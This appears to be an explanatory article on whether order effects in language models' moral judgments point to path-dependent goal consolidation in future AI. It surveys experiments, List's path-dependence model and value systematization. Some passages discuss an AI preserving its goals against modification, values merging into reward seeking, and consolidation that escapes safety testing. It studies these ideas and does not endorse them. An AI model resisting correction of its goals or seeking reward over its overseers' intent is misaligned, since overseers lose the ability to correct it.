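# What order effects in a language model's conversation reveal about how a future AI would settle its goals

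## What is the argument from order effects to an AI's lasting goals?

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order in which questions, options or considerations are presented. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show order effects when they answer moral questions. Some writers on AI risk expect that a future AI with a lasting memory and the power to change itself would resolve the conflicts among its values, and that its final goals would depend on small accidents along the way. The two ideas are similar, but it is less clear whether order effects in today's models are evidence for this prediction about future AI.

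Suppose someone asks a model about two dilemmas in one conversation. In the first, a pharmacist finds that a colleague has been slipping medicine to patients who cannot pay, and wonders whether to report him. The model advises her to keep quiet because the patients' need outweighs the rule. In the second, a teacher finds that a pupil with a sick parent copied an essay, and the model again advises keeping quiet. The person then starts over and asks about the teacher first. This time the model tells the teacher to report the copying, out of fairness to the rest of the class. A day later, the person opens a new conversation and asks only about the teacher. The model still advises reporting, and the pharmacist case no longer affects its answer.

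That example is hypothetical, though several experiments come close to it. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models dilemmas that set two values against each other. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against changed the judgment in 13–22% of cases. The effect does not always appear. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asked 12 models a series of questions about patients competing for a scarce treatment, first in one continuous conversation and then with each question alone. The overall pattern of answers stayed the same.

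People show order effects too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among respondents asked about Clinton first, 50% rated Clinton honest and 60% rated Gore honest. Among those asked about Gore first, 57% rated Clinton honest and 68% rated Gore honest. For moral dilemmas, *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) suggests that a principle brought to mind by one case may stay active and govern the next. That would fit the pharmacist and the teacher reasonably well.

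The change disappears overnight because it depends on the model's context, not its weights. The weights are the numbers that developers set during training, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The context is the text the model reads when it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes that software has loaded in. The model's earlier replies are part of that text, so its verdict on the pharmacist is in the context when the teacher's question arrives. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated this influence in 22 models by writing either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer (is chess a sport?) and then asking a related question (is chess mainly a hobby?). The two conversations differed by only that word and the weights were identical, but the second answer shifted. This kind of order effect, in which a model's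 own earlier answers shift its later ones, is called carryover.

A fresh context is a new conversation containing nothing from earlier ones, so the same weights process a text without the pharmacist in it. But an application can copy old text into a new conversation, which is then no longer fresh. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to act as a character who must decide, for instance, how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. A sentence about the character's past good or bad conduct changed the choice, though it was irrelevant to the money. La Cava and Tagarelli point out that AI agents already carry records of earlier actions this way, through conversation history or memory.

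A value conflict occurs when two of an agent's values call for different actions, as honesty and kindness do for the teacher. Goal consolidation is the process by which an agent turns conflicting values into one stable set of priorities. *Value systematization*, an essay on how AI values might become coherent, describes one form of consolidation, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone who at first separately valued honesty, following rules and caring for the sick might come to treat all three as ways of reducing suffering.

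A process is path-dependent if its end result depends on the sequence of steps taken as well as on the starting point and the evidence. Let V be an agent's values and S(V, a) its values after it has settled conflict a. The process is path-independent if S(S(V, a), b) = S(S(V, b), a) for every V and every pair of conflicts, and path-dependent otherwise. Courts that follow precedent are often suspected of path dependence, since an early ruling binds later judges whether or not it was right.

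The chatbot in the illustration does not fit this notation, because it has no V that changes. Its answer depends on fixed weights and a varying context, and the order effect exists entirely in the context. For the order effect to influence lasting goals, something has to move from the context into a part of the system that persists.

### The five steps

No author seems to state the whole argument. Its parts appear in different literatures, and the following version is a reconstruction from them.

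1. Language models' value judgments depend on order.
2. This shows that the models have no settled way of resolving value conflicts. *(Disputed.)*
3. A future agent will start from similarly unsettled values. *(Disputed.)*
4. It will resolve its value conflicts over time and keep the results. *(Disputed.)*
5. So its final goals will depend on accidents of order.

The experimental papers supply step 1 and something close to step 2. The closest match for steps 3 to 5 is *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They expect an AI to notice its inner conflicts, resolve them using whatever preferences it has at the time, and eventually reach a state in which its core preferences hardly change. They do not mention order effects in conversations.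 The 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes a similar process in an agent built on a language model, with just enough memory for its conclusions about its goals to last.

Experimenters have measured step 1 directly, but the inference in step 2 is harder to support. Tennant and colleagues hold that if an irrelevant change in presentation leads a model to conflicting conclusions on the same dilemma, its underlying reasoning is flawed, just as a model's arithmetic would be flawed if it answered 4 to 3 + 1 and 5 to 1 + 3. The comparison is imperfect because sums have one answer, whereas Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. An agent might give honesty and kindness definite weights and still decide either way when the two are evenly balanced. Similarly, few people would conclude from the Gallup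 poll that Americans in 1997 had no settled idea of what honesty is.

Some order effects may come more from the questionnaire than from the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. In Kang's pilot on one small model, the answer probabilities were nearly all-or-nothing for 17 of 18 question pairs, and changing which label stood for which answer altered some of the results. For this reason, careful studies such as *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) present every pair of options in both orders to reduce the influence of position. These studies treat the order effect as a measurement problem, but step 2 is only supported if the effect reflects something about the model itself.

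A model can become less sensitive to order without having worked out what it values. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reinforcement learning on self-rewarded moral arguments more than halved how often a model flipped its verdict when the options came in reverse order. Yet the model sided with whichever party to a dispute was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more. So if step 2 holds at all, it probably holds only as a tendency.

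Step 3 is a forecast. One reason to accept it is that the first very capable agents may well be language models with memory and tools attached. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* points out that nobody has written down such a system's top-level goals, which are only implicit in the weights, and this leaves the agent much to be unsure about. However, developers will do a great deal more training before then, and that training might leave few conflicts open. Order effects in advice to a teacher may also not carry over to an agent's own goals, because such advice is a judgment about someone else's conduct. A model could waver over it while pursuing its own tasks single-mindedly.

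Step 4 claims that the agent will resolve conflicts among its goals and that it will keep the results. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* supports the first claim with the example of an agent that wants both to make paperclips and to collect stamps. Such an agent cannot pursue both at full effort, so once it sees that its goals compete for resources over time, it has a reason to rank them. The essay compares the change to a liquid turning solid, because the agent at first takes on whatever goals users give it and later holds explicit beliefs about its priorities and resists changing them.

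The claim that an AI would keep its goals rests on an older idea, reflective stability. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen et al., 2024) defines a property of an AI as reflectively stable if the AI preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the standard example, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed. For the same reason, an AI devoted to making paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it kind. Many different sets of goals are stable in this way, so an agent that reaches one of them has no reason of its own to change it. Even before that point, the values an agent already has can affect how willing it is to learn new ones, as Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection*. This gives an advantage to whichever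 values come first.

The doubters question whether an AI has to resolve its conflicting goals at all. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two researchers debate whether high capability requires one goal that stays fixed across all contexts, or only the ability to work well towards whichever goal a given context brings up. One maintains that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection. The other's position allows for a highly capable agent that never consolidates its goals. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* draws a related distinction between internal coherence and behavioural flexibility, meaning the ability to get round obstacles to some end. A system might skilfully pursue a series of goals that are inconsistent with one another.

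Experiments have done little to decide this. As of September 2025, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* could cite only one directly relevant study. In it, Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation moved sensibly from a subgoal back up to its parent goal, which is quite different from an agent reconsidering its top-level goals.

Even if steps 2 to 4 are all true, step 5 does not quite follow. It also requires that the way the agent settles one conflict affects how it settles the next. An agent that collected every conflict it knew of and weighed them all together would reach the same result whatever order they had arrived in. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that small twists in the thoughts of an AI that has just begun to modify itself could let some odd preference win out over all the others. As an illustration, they describe people they know who trace their adult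 outlook to a single thought they had one day at the age of five, six or seven. This is weak evidence, because nobody can check how those people would have turned out without that thought. Formal examples are a better test of whether order can matter in this way, because both orders can be worked through.

### Where the comparison strains

Three differences separate a chatbot's order effect from the process in step 4:

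- **Persistence:** an order effect in a conversation ends with its context, while a consolidated goal has to outlast every context.
- **Scale:** the experiments cover a handful of judgments at a time, while a future agent might settle thousands of conflicts across many copies of itself, and over that many decisions early accidents could either average out or compound.
- **Deliberateness:** a model answering a question is not trying to settle its values, while an agent that set out to do so might notice that order was swaying it and correct for that.

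Before releasing a model, developers test its safety by observing what it does in many situations, often starting from a fresh context. If its later goals depend on the order in which it meets its conflicts, these tests describe only its starting point. Two copies with the same weights and the same test scores could spend a few months on different work and end with different priorities. Testers could try to prompt reasoning about goals in advance, as *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* recommends, but the essay also says there are too many possible lines of reasoning to cover thoroughly.

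Path independence would not make the outcome good. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI whose preferences start out alien will very likely still have alien preferences after reflecting on them, and that worry applies whether or not order matters. But if order made no difference, developers could in principle let one copy reflect under supervision, see where it settled, and expect other copies with the same evidence to settle there too. With path dependence, the same test would show them only one of many possible outcomes.

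## Can the order in which conflicts are settled change what an agent ends up valuing?

Suppose an agent holds three values and has a preference between each pair. It prefers honesty to kindness with a strength of 3, kindness to following rules with a strength of 2, and following rules to honesty with a strength of 1, perhaps because some rules require it to keep secrets. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three values can respect all of them.

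An agent can reach a ranking by sequential settling, in which it resolves conflicts one at a time and treats each result as fixed when resolving the next. Here it accepts the first two preferences it meets and derives the third from them.

| First two preferences met | Derived from them | Final ranking | Preference overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C | C over A (strength 1) |
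| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A | A over B (strength 3) |
| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B | B over C (strength 2) |

The three preferences can arrive in six orders, and each ranking results from two of those orders. The agent always overrules the preference that arrives last, however strong it is. If that is the preference for honesty over kindness, the agent gives up its strongest view and ranks honesty lowest.

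The alternative is joint settling, which resolves all known conflicts together and so ignores their order. The simplest version drops the weakest preference, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. Another version, a least-squares fit, gives each value a score and makes the gaps between scores match the strengths as closely as possible. A perfect match would require

s_A − s_B = 3, s_B − s_C = 2, s_C − s_A = 1.

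The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 6, so no scores can satisfy all three equations. The method instead looks for the scores that minimise

(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set the scores to add up to zero. The sum is smallest where its slope with respect to each score is zero. For s_A, this gives 2s_A − s_B − s_C = 3 − 1. Since s_B + s_C = −s_A, we get 3s_A = 2, so s_A = 2/3. The same steps give 3s_B = 2 − 3 and 3s_C = 1 − 2, so s_B and s_C are both −1/3. Honesty ranks first, and kindness and following rules tie.

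The agent's preferences were the same throughout, so the path dependence came from the procedure. An agent can consider its preferences one at a time without path dependence, as long as it keeps all of them. Each value's least-squares score is the total strength of its wins minus that of its losses, divided by three. The agent could therefore keep a running total for each value, adding 3 to A's and subtracting 3 from B's when it considers the first preference, and the final totals would be the same in any order. Sequential settling depends on the order because it discards any preference that conflicts with an earlier conclusion. This doesn't show whether a capable agent would choose to settle its values jointly.

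### When order can matter

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) gives the general condition for path-dependence. The agent in List's model considers propositions one by one. If its earlier conclusions imply an answer, it accepts that answer. Otherwise it follows its initial disposition, the verdict it would give on the proposition in isolation. List calls this rule "priority to the past" and compares it to deciding by precedent.

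In his example, an agent is inclined to accept four claims: young people should be free to plan their own lives after school; if they should, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. If the agent starts with freedom, it validly concludes that national service is unjustifiable, and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If it starts with crime, it validly concludes that national service is justifiable, and later has to deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives.

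List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on a proposition if and only if one consistent set of the agent's initial dispositions implies the proposition and another consistent set implies its negation. Under this rule, opposite answers require an inconsistency in the agent's dispositions, though it may stay hidden until the agent works out what its views imply. Order can also matter in a weaker way when the dispositions have a gap. For example, an agent may accept "P" and "if P then Q" but have no inclination to accept Q. It will accept Q if it considers Q last, but not if it considers Q first.

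How much order matters depends on the rule. List also mentions a rule that gives priority to the present, so that the agent accepts the newest verdict and revises an earlier one. Suppose the agent in the honesty example did this and always gave up the weaker of its two earlier preferences. It would reach A, B, C in four of the six orders, and C, A, B in the two where its weakest preference, C over A, arrived last. If all orders are equally likely, the first ranking is now twice as likely as the second.

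An agent can have inconsistent dispositions even if each of its parts is consistent. List illustrates this with a three-member government that votes on one issue at a time. All three members oppose a tax rise and agree that, without one, the government can afford to raise spending on only two of education, health and defence. Each member wants to raise spending on a different two, so each increase has a majority of two to one. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise and has to turn down whichever spending increase comes up last. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and then has to raise taxes, which every member opposes.

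List proves that when a committee decides propositions one at a time, no method of combining its members' views can always keep the order from affecting the outcome, if the method treats members alike and always reaches a decision on every question. His result would matter for AI if a model's values work like a committee. *Value systematization* discusses the shard framework, which treats an AI's motivations roughly this way, as subagents that negotiate over its goals. It is unclear whether real models work like this, or whether their subagents would vote on one issue at a time.

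Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain why people's choices change with wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 for certain, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 would die for certain, 78% preferred the gamble, although the options were identical. Gold and List suggest that many people are inclined to accept both "it is not worth risking that nobody is saved" and "it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death". The wording determines which principle they consider first, and that principle determines their choice.

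On this account, a framing effect requires that the agent's dispositions conflict and that the two presentations lead it to consider its principles in different orders. This matters to the dispute over whether order effects show that a model's values are unsettled. If a model changes its advice to the teacher because it reasons from its earlier verdict on the pharmacist, then its isolated verdicts are probably inconsistent somewhere. An order effect caused by the question format does not imply this. A model that shows no order effect may still have inconsistent values, because the experiment may not have led it to consider its principles in a different order.

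### Joint methods disagree with one another

Settling the conflicts jointly removes the influence of order, but the result still depends on the method. Dropping the weakest preference put kindness above following rules, while the least-squares fit made them equal. A third method counts how many comparisons each value wins and ignores how strong each preference is. Honesty, kindness and following rules win one each, so all three tie.

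The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, studies a joint method that treats preferences as arrows between options and looks for the ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. For the cycle among A, B and C, three rankings tie (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), because each requires removing one arrow and adding its reverse. These are the same three rankings that sequential settling can produce, so an agent using the joint method would still need some way to choose among them.

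Ties seem to become more common as the number of options grows. In niplav's calculations on small sets, the average number of equally close rankings rose with the size of the set and was about 3.4 for four options. The method is also slow because it checks every possible ranking, and there are 5,040 rankings of seven options and about 2.4 quintillion of 20. A practical agent would have to use shortcuts, and a shortcut that handles conflicts in batches could make the result depend on their order again.

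In a later summary of the wider project, niplav (2023) compares two ways of repairing inconsistent preferences on seven criteria and reports that two of the criteria are incompatible. An agent choosing a method therefore has to make a value judgment about which criteria matter more. For example, agents might reasonably disagree about whether it is worse to delete a preference they have or to invent one they lack. If an agent's view on this depends on what it has recently been thinking about, even a joint method can lead to an accidental result.

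### Value systematization

*Value systematization*, by Richard Ngo, describes a less mechanical kind of settling, in which values merge into simpler, broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise welfare. He describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning the preservation of values the agent already has. Utilitarians give simplicity much more weight than most people do.

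Ngo's examples suggest how order could matter, though he does not discuss it specifically. He suggests that an AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting", while one that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might combine them into "getting high reward". If an AI holds all three values, which broad value it ends up with could depend on whether it first meets a situation that links obedience with morality or one that links obedience with appearing trustworthy.

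Ngo considers an AI that merges all but one of its values into a single value. The remaining value is then a relatively complicated exception, and further training that favours simplicity may discard it. In the example above, the AI would lose either its concern with appearing trustworthy or its human morality. Ngo accepts that this is speculative, but it shows how an early merger could have a lasting effect.

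Ngo suggests that novel inputs might trigger systematization, so an AI might not start systematizing its values until its circumstances change. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. If he is right, two copies of an AI that meet different novel situations first could start reorganising their values around different problems.

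Conservatism should limit how far this goes, but the limit depends on what the agent compares each proposed change with. If it uses its original values, it can reject any change that strays too far. Using only its current values leaves much more room for path dependence, because a series of small steps could take the agent somewhere it would have refused to go in one step. Ngo expects early AGIs (AIs with broadly human-level abilities) to be more conservative than humans, partly because they have less need to simplify, but he doesn't specify which comparison they would make.

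### Regular and chaotic reflection

Reflection on one's values can be regular or chaotic. Regular reflection treats a value conflict as uncertainty about what is worth valuing, and it reaches the same answer by any route. Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities given evidence, works this way because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor. Starting from even odds, a factor of 4 followed by a factor of ½ gives odds of 2 to 1, as does ½ followed by 4.

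Chaotic reflection happens when an agent also has rules about its rules and applies them in varying order. Suppose an agent has two rules for settling conflicts, "keep the older view" and "keep the more strongly held view". When these conflict, the agent has to choose between them. If the rule about age is the older one and the rule about strength is the more strongly held, each rule selects itself. The agent will keep whichever it applies first, and afterwards its choice will look justified by its own standards.

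An agent that eventually reflects in a regular way may still reflect chaotically at first, because it needs settled rules before it can apply them consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect small twists to matter most when an AI has just begun to modify itself. However, an agent that understood how messy its early reflection had been might see no reason to respect the results. It might reinterpret its earlier commitments or return to its original values and start again. To return to those values, it would need to have kept a record of them and still care about them, and chaotic reflection could undermine both.

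### Does consolidation have to happen?

The usual reason to expect an agent to make its preferences consistent is that it can lose money if they form a cycle. Suppose the agent in the first example can pay a cent to swap one option for another that it prefers. It holds B and pays to get A, then pays to swap A for C, and then C for B. It now holds B again but is three cents poorer, and it could repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

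This argument is open to doubt because the agent approved of every trade. Someone with consistent preferences would see the round trip as a pure loss, but the agent also saw each trade as an improvement, and it has no obvious reason to give the lost money more weight than the improvements. Similarly, an agent that values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2 is, by its own valuations, indifferent between $1 and $2, so it has no clear reason to mind losing a dollar. If its valuations can justify almost anything, they can justify becoming less coherent as well as more coherent.

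Human behaviour gives evidence for both answers. Gold and List describe experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people chose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one. In a casino version, 81% of those who preferred to play for the likely win put a higher price on the unlikely one. Some participants kept paying the experimenters to switch between the gambles without ever playing them. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally want their preferences not to depend on wording, though they are often unsure how to resolve an inconsistency once they notice it. People also seem to become more coherent with age, though this is only an impression.

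A second doubt concerns value systematization in particular. A commenter on *Value systematization* asks why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would switch to caring about some simpler W that generates them, when it could use W as a shortcut and go on caring about X, Y and Z. Ngo replies that separate values often don't determine what to do when they clash, so an agent has to simplify them if it wants clear answers. Another commenter points out that an agent could instead add a special case for each clash, as chess experts gradually learn exceptions to general principles. Its values would become more complicated, and it would never need a single ranking.

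Something similar can happen in List's model, where the principle that preferences must form a ranking is itself a proposition that the agent can accept or reject. If the agent considers the principle first, it has to overrule one of its three preferences later. If it considers all three preferences first, they rule the principle out, and the agent keeps its cyclic preferences. The order in which an agent thinks about its values could therefore affect whether it consolidates them.

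Outside pressure might make an agent more consistent even if it has no reason of its own to become so. niplav (2023) suggests that agents may start as collections of simpler agents and change under pressure from exploitation and through internal bargaining. Developers may also train AIs to be consistent because customers find inconsistent ones unreliable. Both seem more likely to affect preferences that cost money or attract complaints than preferences that rarely matter.

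### Do today's models have cycles to resolve?

The order in which conflicts are settled matters less if language models already rank their values consistently. *Do large language models rank moral values* tested five models, queried between January and April 2026, for cycles like the one among A, B and C. Each prompt gave two one-sentence situations and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The experiment covered all 21 pairs of principles in six sets of situations, from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model.

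For every choice, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer. A set fits a single ranking if the model favours the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair, and fits decisively if the model does so at least 90% of the time. They also checked whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, as they might if a model drew on several moral outlooks.

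| Model | Fits one ranking (of 12) | Fits decisively | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total (of 60)** | **36** | **8** | **13** |

The other 24 sets contained at least one cycle. The models' choices were still far from random, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of choices over seven principles form a ranking. Each pair had its own prompt, so no choice could influence another. The test therefore measures something close to List's initial dispositions, and for the 24 sets with cycles, his theorem implies that a strictly sequential agent could reach different rankings depending on which conflicts it settled first.

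Many of these cycles may come from the question format. Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In eight combinations neither order produced a ranking, and in four of those the same three principles formed a cycle in both orders. One of these cycles appeared in both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. It involved a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looked like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. Some cycles therefore seem to persist when the order is reversed, but this seems uncommon.

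Averaging each model's choices across all 12 sets, which is a form of joint settling, made four of the five models look much tidier, each with a single ranking that put physical care first and loyalty last. But Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did, so the averaging created that structure. An AI that consolidated its values this way might end up with a clear ranking that had not guided most of its earlier decisions.

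Averaging a model's preferences across settings can also create a cycle. Suppose that in one setting a model favours x over y with probability 0.9, y over z with 0.6 and x over z with 0.9. In another setting, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each setting gives a consistent ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

The researchers turned reasoning off in all five models because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had deliberated. Models that explain themselves before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, so the cycles might be rarer, or different, in models that think first. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more serious than the loyalty violations at every severity level, so the models' apparent preference for physical care over loyalty may partly reflect how bad the particular acts were. This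 affects what the rankings mean, but not whether the models' preferences among three situations form a cycle.

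## What order effects have been measured in language models' value judgments?

Researchers have measured three kinds of order effect in language models, often under the same name. The first comes from the order of the answer options, such as listing "report him" before or after "keep quiet" in a question about the pharmacist. The second comes from the order of the considerations within a dilemma, such as mentioning the patients' need before or after the rule. The third is carryover, in which a model's verdict on the pharmacist affects its later verdict on the teacher.

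Only carryover resembles sequential settling, in which an agent builds on its past decisions. A model that favours whichever option comes first has no earlier decision to treat as fixed. A model that gives extra weight to the last argument it read is a little closer, but it is still making a single decision.

### The order of answer options

A yes/no question ties each verdict to one word and one position on the page. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of the pharmacist's silence, and "yes" again when asked in a fresh context whether it opposes the silence. The model might have no settled view of the case, or it might just favour the word "yes" or the option that comes first. Researchers often check for bias by reversing a question in this way, but they can't tell from the result which explanation is right.

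In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) independently varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels to separate their effects. Ten leading models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang also estimated each model's stance on a graded scale, without a yes/no format.

The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Someone who only reversed the questions might have concluded that these models had incoherent moral views, but most of the inconsistency came from how they responded to the answer format.

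Several of the newest models showed the opposite pattern. They looked consistent when the question was reversed, but they had a bias toward a particular verdict, as large as 0.42 on Huang's measure, that changing the word and position could not reveal. The usual check can miss this bias because it adds all the effects together. If the word "yes" and its position moved a model by 0.3 in one direction and the verdict moved it by 0.3 in the other, the check would show no bias.

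Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. Classifiers from two different model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the resulting stances correlated strongly with the graded scale (median 0.87). So the models seem to have fairly stable stances even in many cases where their yes/no answers are unstable. This weakens the case for treating option-order effects as a sign of unsettled values, and suggests caution about the order-sensitive moral rankings in the previous section.

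### The order of considerations

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the largest experiment on the order of arguments. They split each of 200 short dilemmas into a scenario, an argument for acting and an argument against. Half the dilemmas came from everyday life, and half were about choices that an AI agent might face. In one, the user is buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops.

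A simulated user described the dilemma, gave the two arguments in either order, and ended by asking, "So what do I do?" The arguments came either together in the first message or in separate messages with a reply from the model in between. In some versions the user also stated an opinion, remarked on the weather or raised a new fact. The experiment ran 12,000 of these conversations with each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Another model rated each answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

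Changing the order of the arguments switched the final advice between recommending the action and not recommending it in 13–22% of cases. Giving the arguments in one message instead of two switched the advice in 10–24% of cases.

On average, swapping the two arguments made no significant difference for any of the four models when both came in one message. When they came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later argument. The odds of a more favourable judgment were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high when the argument for acting came last. If a model had a 50% chance of recommending the action when the objection came last, it would have about a 60–62% chance with the order reversed.

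Late objections had a more reliable effect than late arguments in favour. All four models judged the action less favourably when the objection came last, in its own message, than when both arguments arrived together. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro judged it significantly more favourably when the argument in favour came last.

When the arguments came in separate messages, the later one had the advantage, even though the model's first reply was already in the context before the second argument arrived. In List's terms, this looks more like priority to the present than priority to the past, so the study gives little support to the idea that a model's early verdicts become fixed.

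The result may not be due to order alone. Tennant and colleagues note that a user who raises a new argument in a later message might seem to be arguing for that side. If someone hears advice to buy the cheap goods and then mentions the sweatshops, a human adviser might reasonably infer that the person has doubts. Giving both arguments in one message removes most of this cue and also removes the average effect of order.

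### How much of this is chance?

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. A study of how often judgments flip when the order changes needs to account for this rate, because some of the flips would have happened anyway.

Tennant and colleagues did not measure how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 and used one fixed random seed per model because more seeds would have cost too much. They acknowledge that commercial models are not entirely deterministic even at this setting. Errors by the model that rated the answers would also make some answers appear to flip when they had not. That model gave exactly the same rating as human raters 86% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 94% of the time.

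Even at a temperature of 0, a changed answer to a borderline dilemma may not be caused by order specifically. If a model is almost evenly split on a case, any trivial change to the prompt might change its answer, including swapping two sentences. To attribute the change to order, researchers would need to know how often equally trivial edits that leave the order alone also change the answer.

Flip rates are also a poor measure of how strongly order affects a judgment. Suppose a model recommends acting with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability p + q − p² − q², averaged over the two orders, so the change in order adds (p − q)² to the flip rate.

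If changing the order raises the chance that a model recommends acting from 45% to 55%, for instance, two runs in different orders disagree 50.5% of the time, and two runs in the same order disagree 49.5% of the time. The ten-point shift therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. If a model always recommends acting in one order and never in the other, every flip is due to order. A flip rate of 13–22% could come from dilemmas of either kind.

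*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which tested whether a run of earlier verdicts biases a model's next one, gives a rough idea of the noise floor. As a baseline, each of 12 models judged the same items ten times, each time in a fresh context, and on average 96.9% of a model's answers to an item agreed. Two runs would disagree about 6% of the time if the other 3.1% were spread evenly over the items, and about 3% of the time if they were concentrated in a few items on which the model was evenly split. The noise floor was therefore probably between 3% and 6%.

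The other estimate comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city, and later let them change their answer. In one condition the model could not see its first answer and received no useful advice, so any change came from random sampling or small differences in the prompt.

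When Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, could not see its earlier answers, it changed 32.5% of them, averaged over agreeing, opposing and no advice. It changed 85.0% after opposing advice and almost none after agreeing advice, which implies a rate of about 12% with no advice.

Neither estimate applies directly to Tennant and colleagues' results, because both studies used a temperature of 1, which makes answers more random, and neither used moral dilemmas. Tennant and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which should lower the noise floor, and dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, which should raise it. If the floor is 3%, most of the 13–22% would be a real effect of order, but if it is 12%, the bottom of that range could be almost entirely noise.

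The average shift towards the later argument is more trustworthy. Random flips have no preferred direction, so they would largely cancel out over 12,000 conversations per model, yet all four models shifted the same way. When the arguments came in a single message, there was no such shift, so those flips might be noise or real order effects that run in opposite directions in different dilemmas.

### Do models hold on to their own verdicts?

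Kumaran and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether models stick to answers they have already given. After the first answer, a second prompt either showed that answer or replaced it with "xx". It also reported advice from another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could control whether the advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was missing. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions of this set-up.

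| | Changed its answer, own answer visible | Changed its answer, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| No advice | 0% | about 12% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to path dependence. When the model couldn't see its first answer, it changed about one answer in eight for no good reason, so some of its first answers were accidents of sampling. It never changed an answer it could see. Seeing its first answers therefore made the model more consistent by preserving them, including the accidental ones. An agent that settled its goals by consulting a record of its own decisions could become stable in the same way, with no sign afterwards that a different first answer had been nearly as likely.

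Showing the model its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an earlier answer when it was visible.

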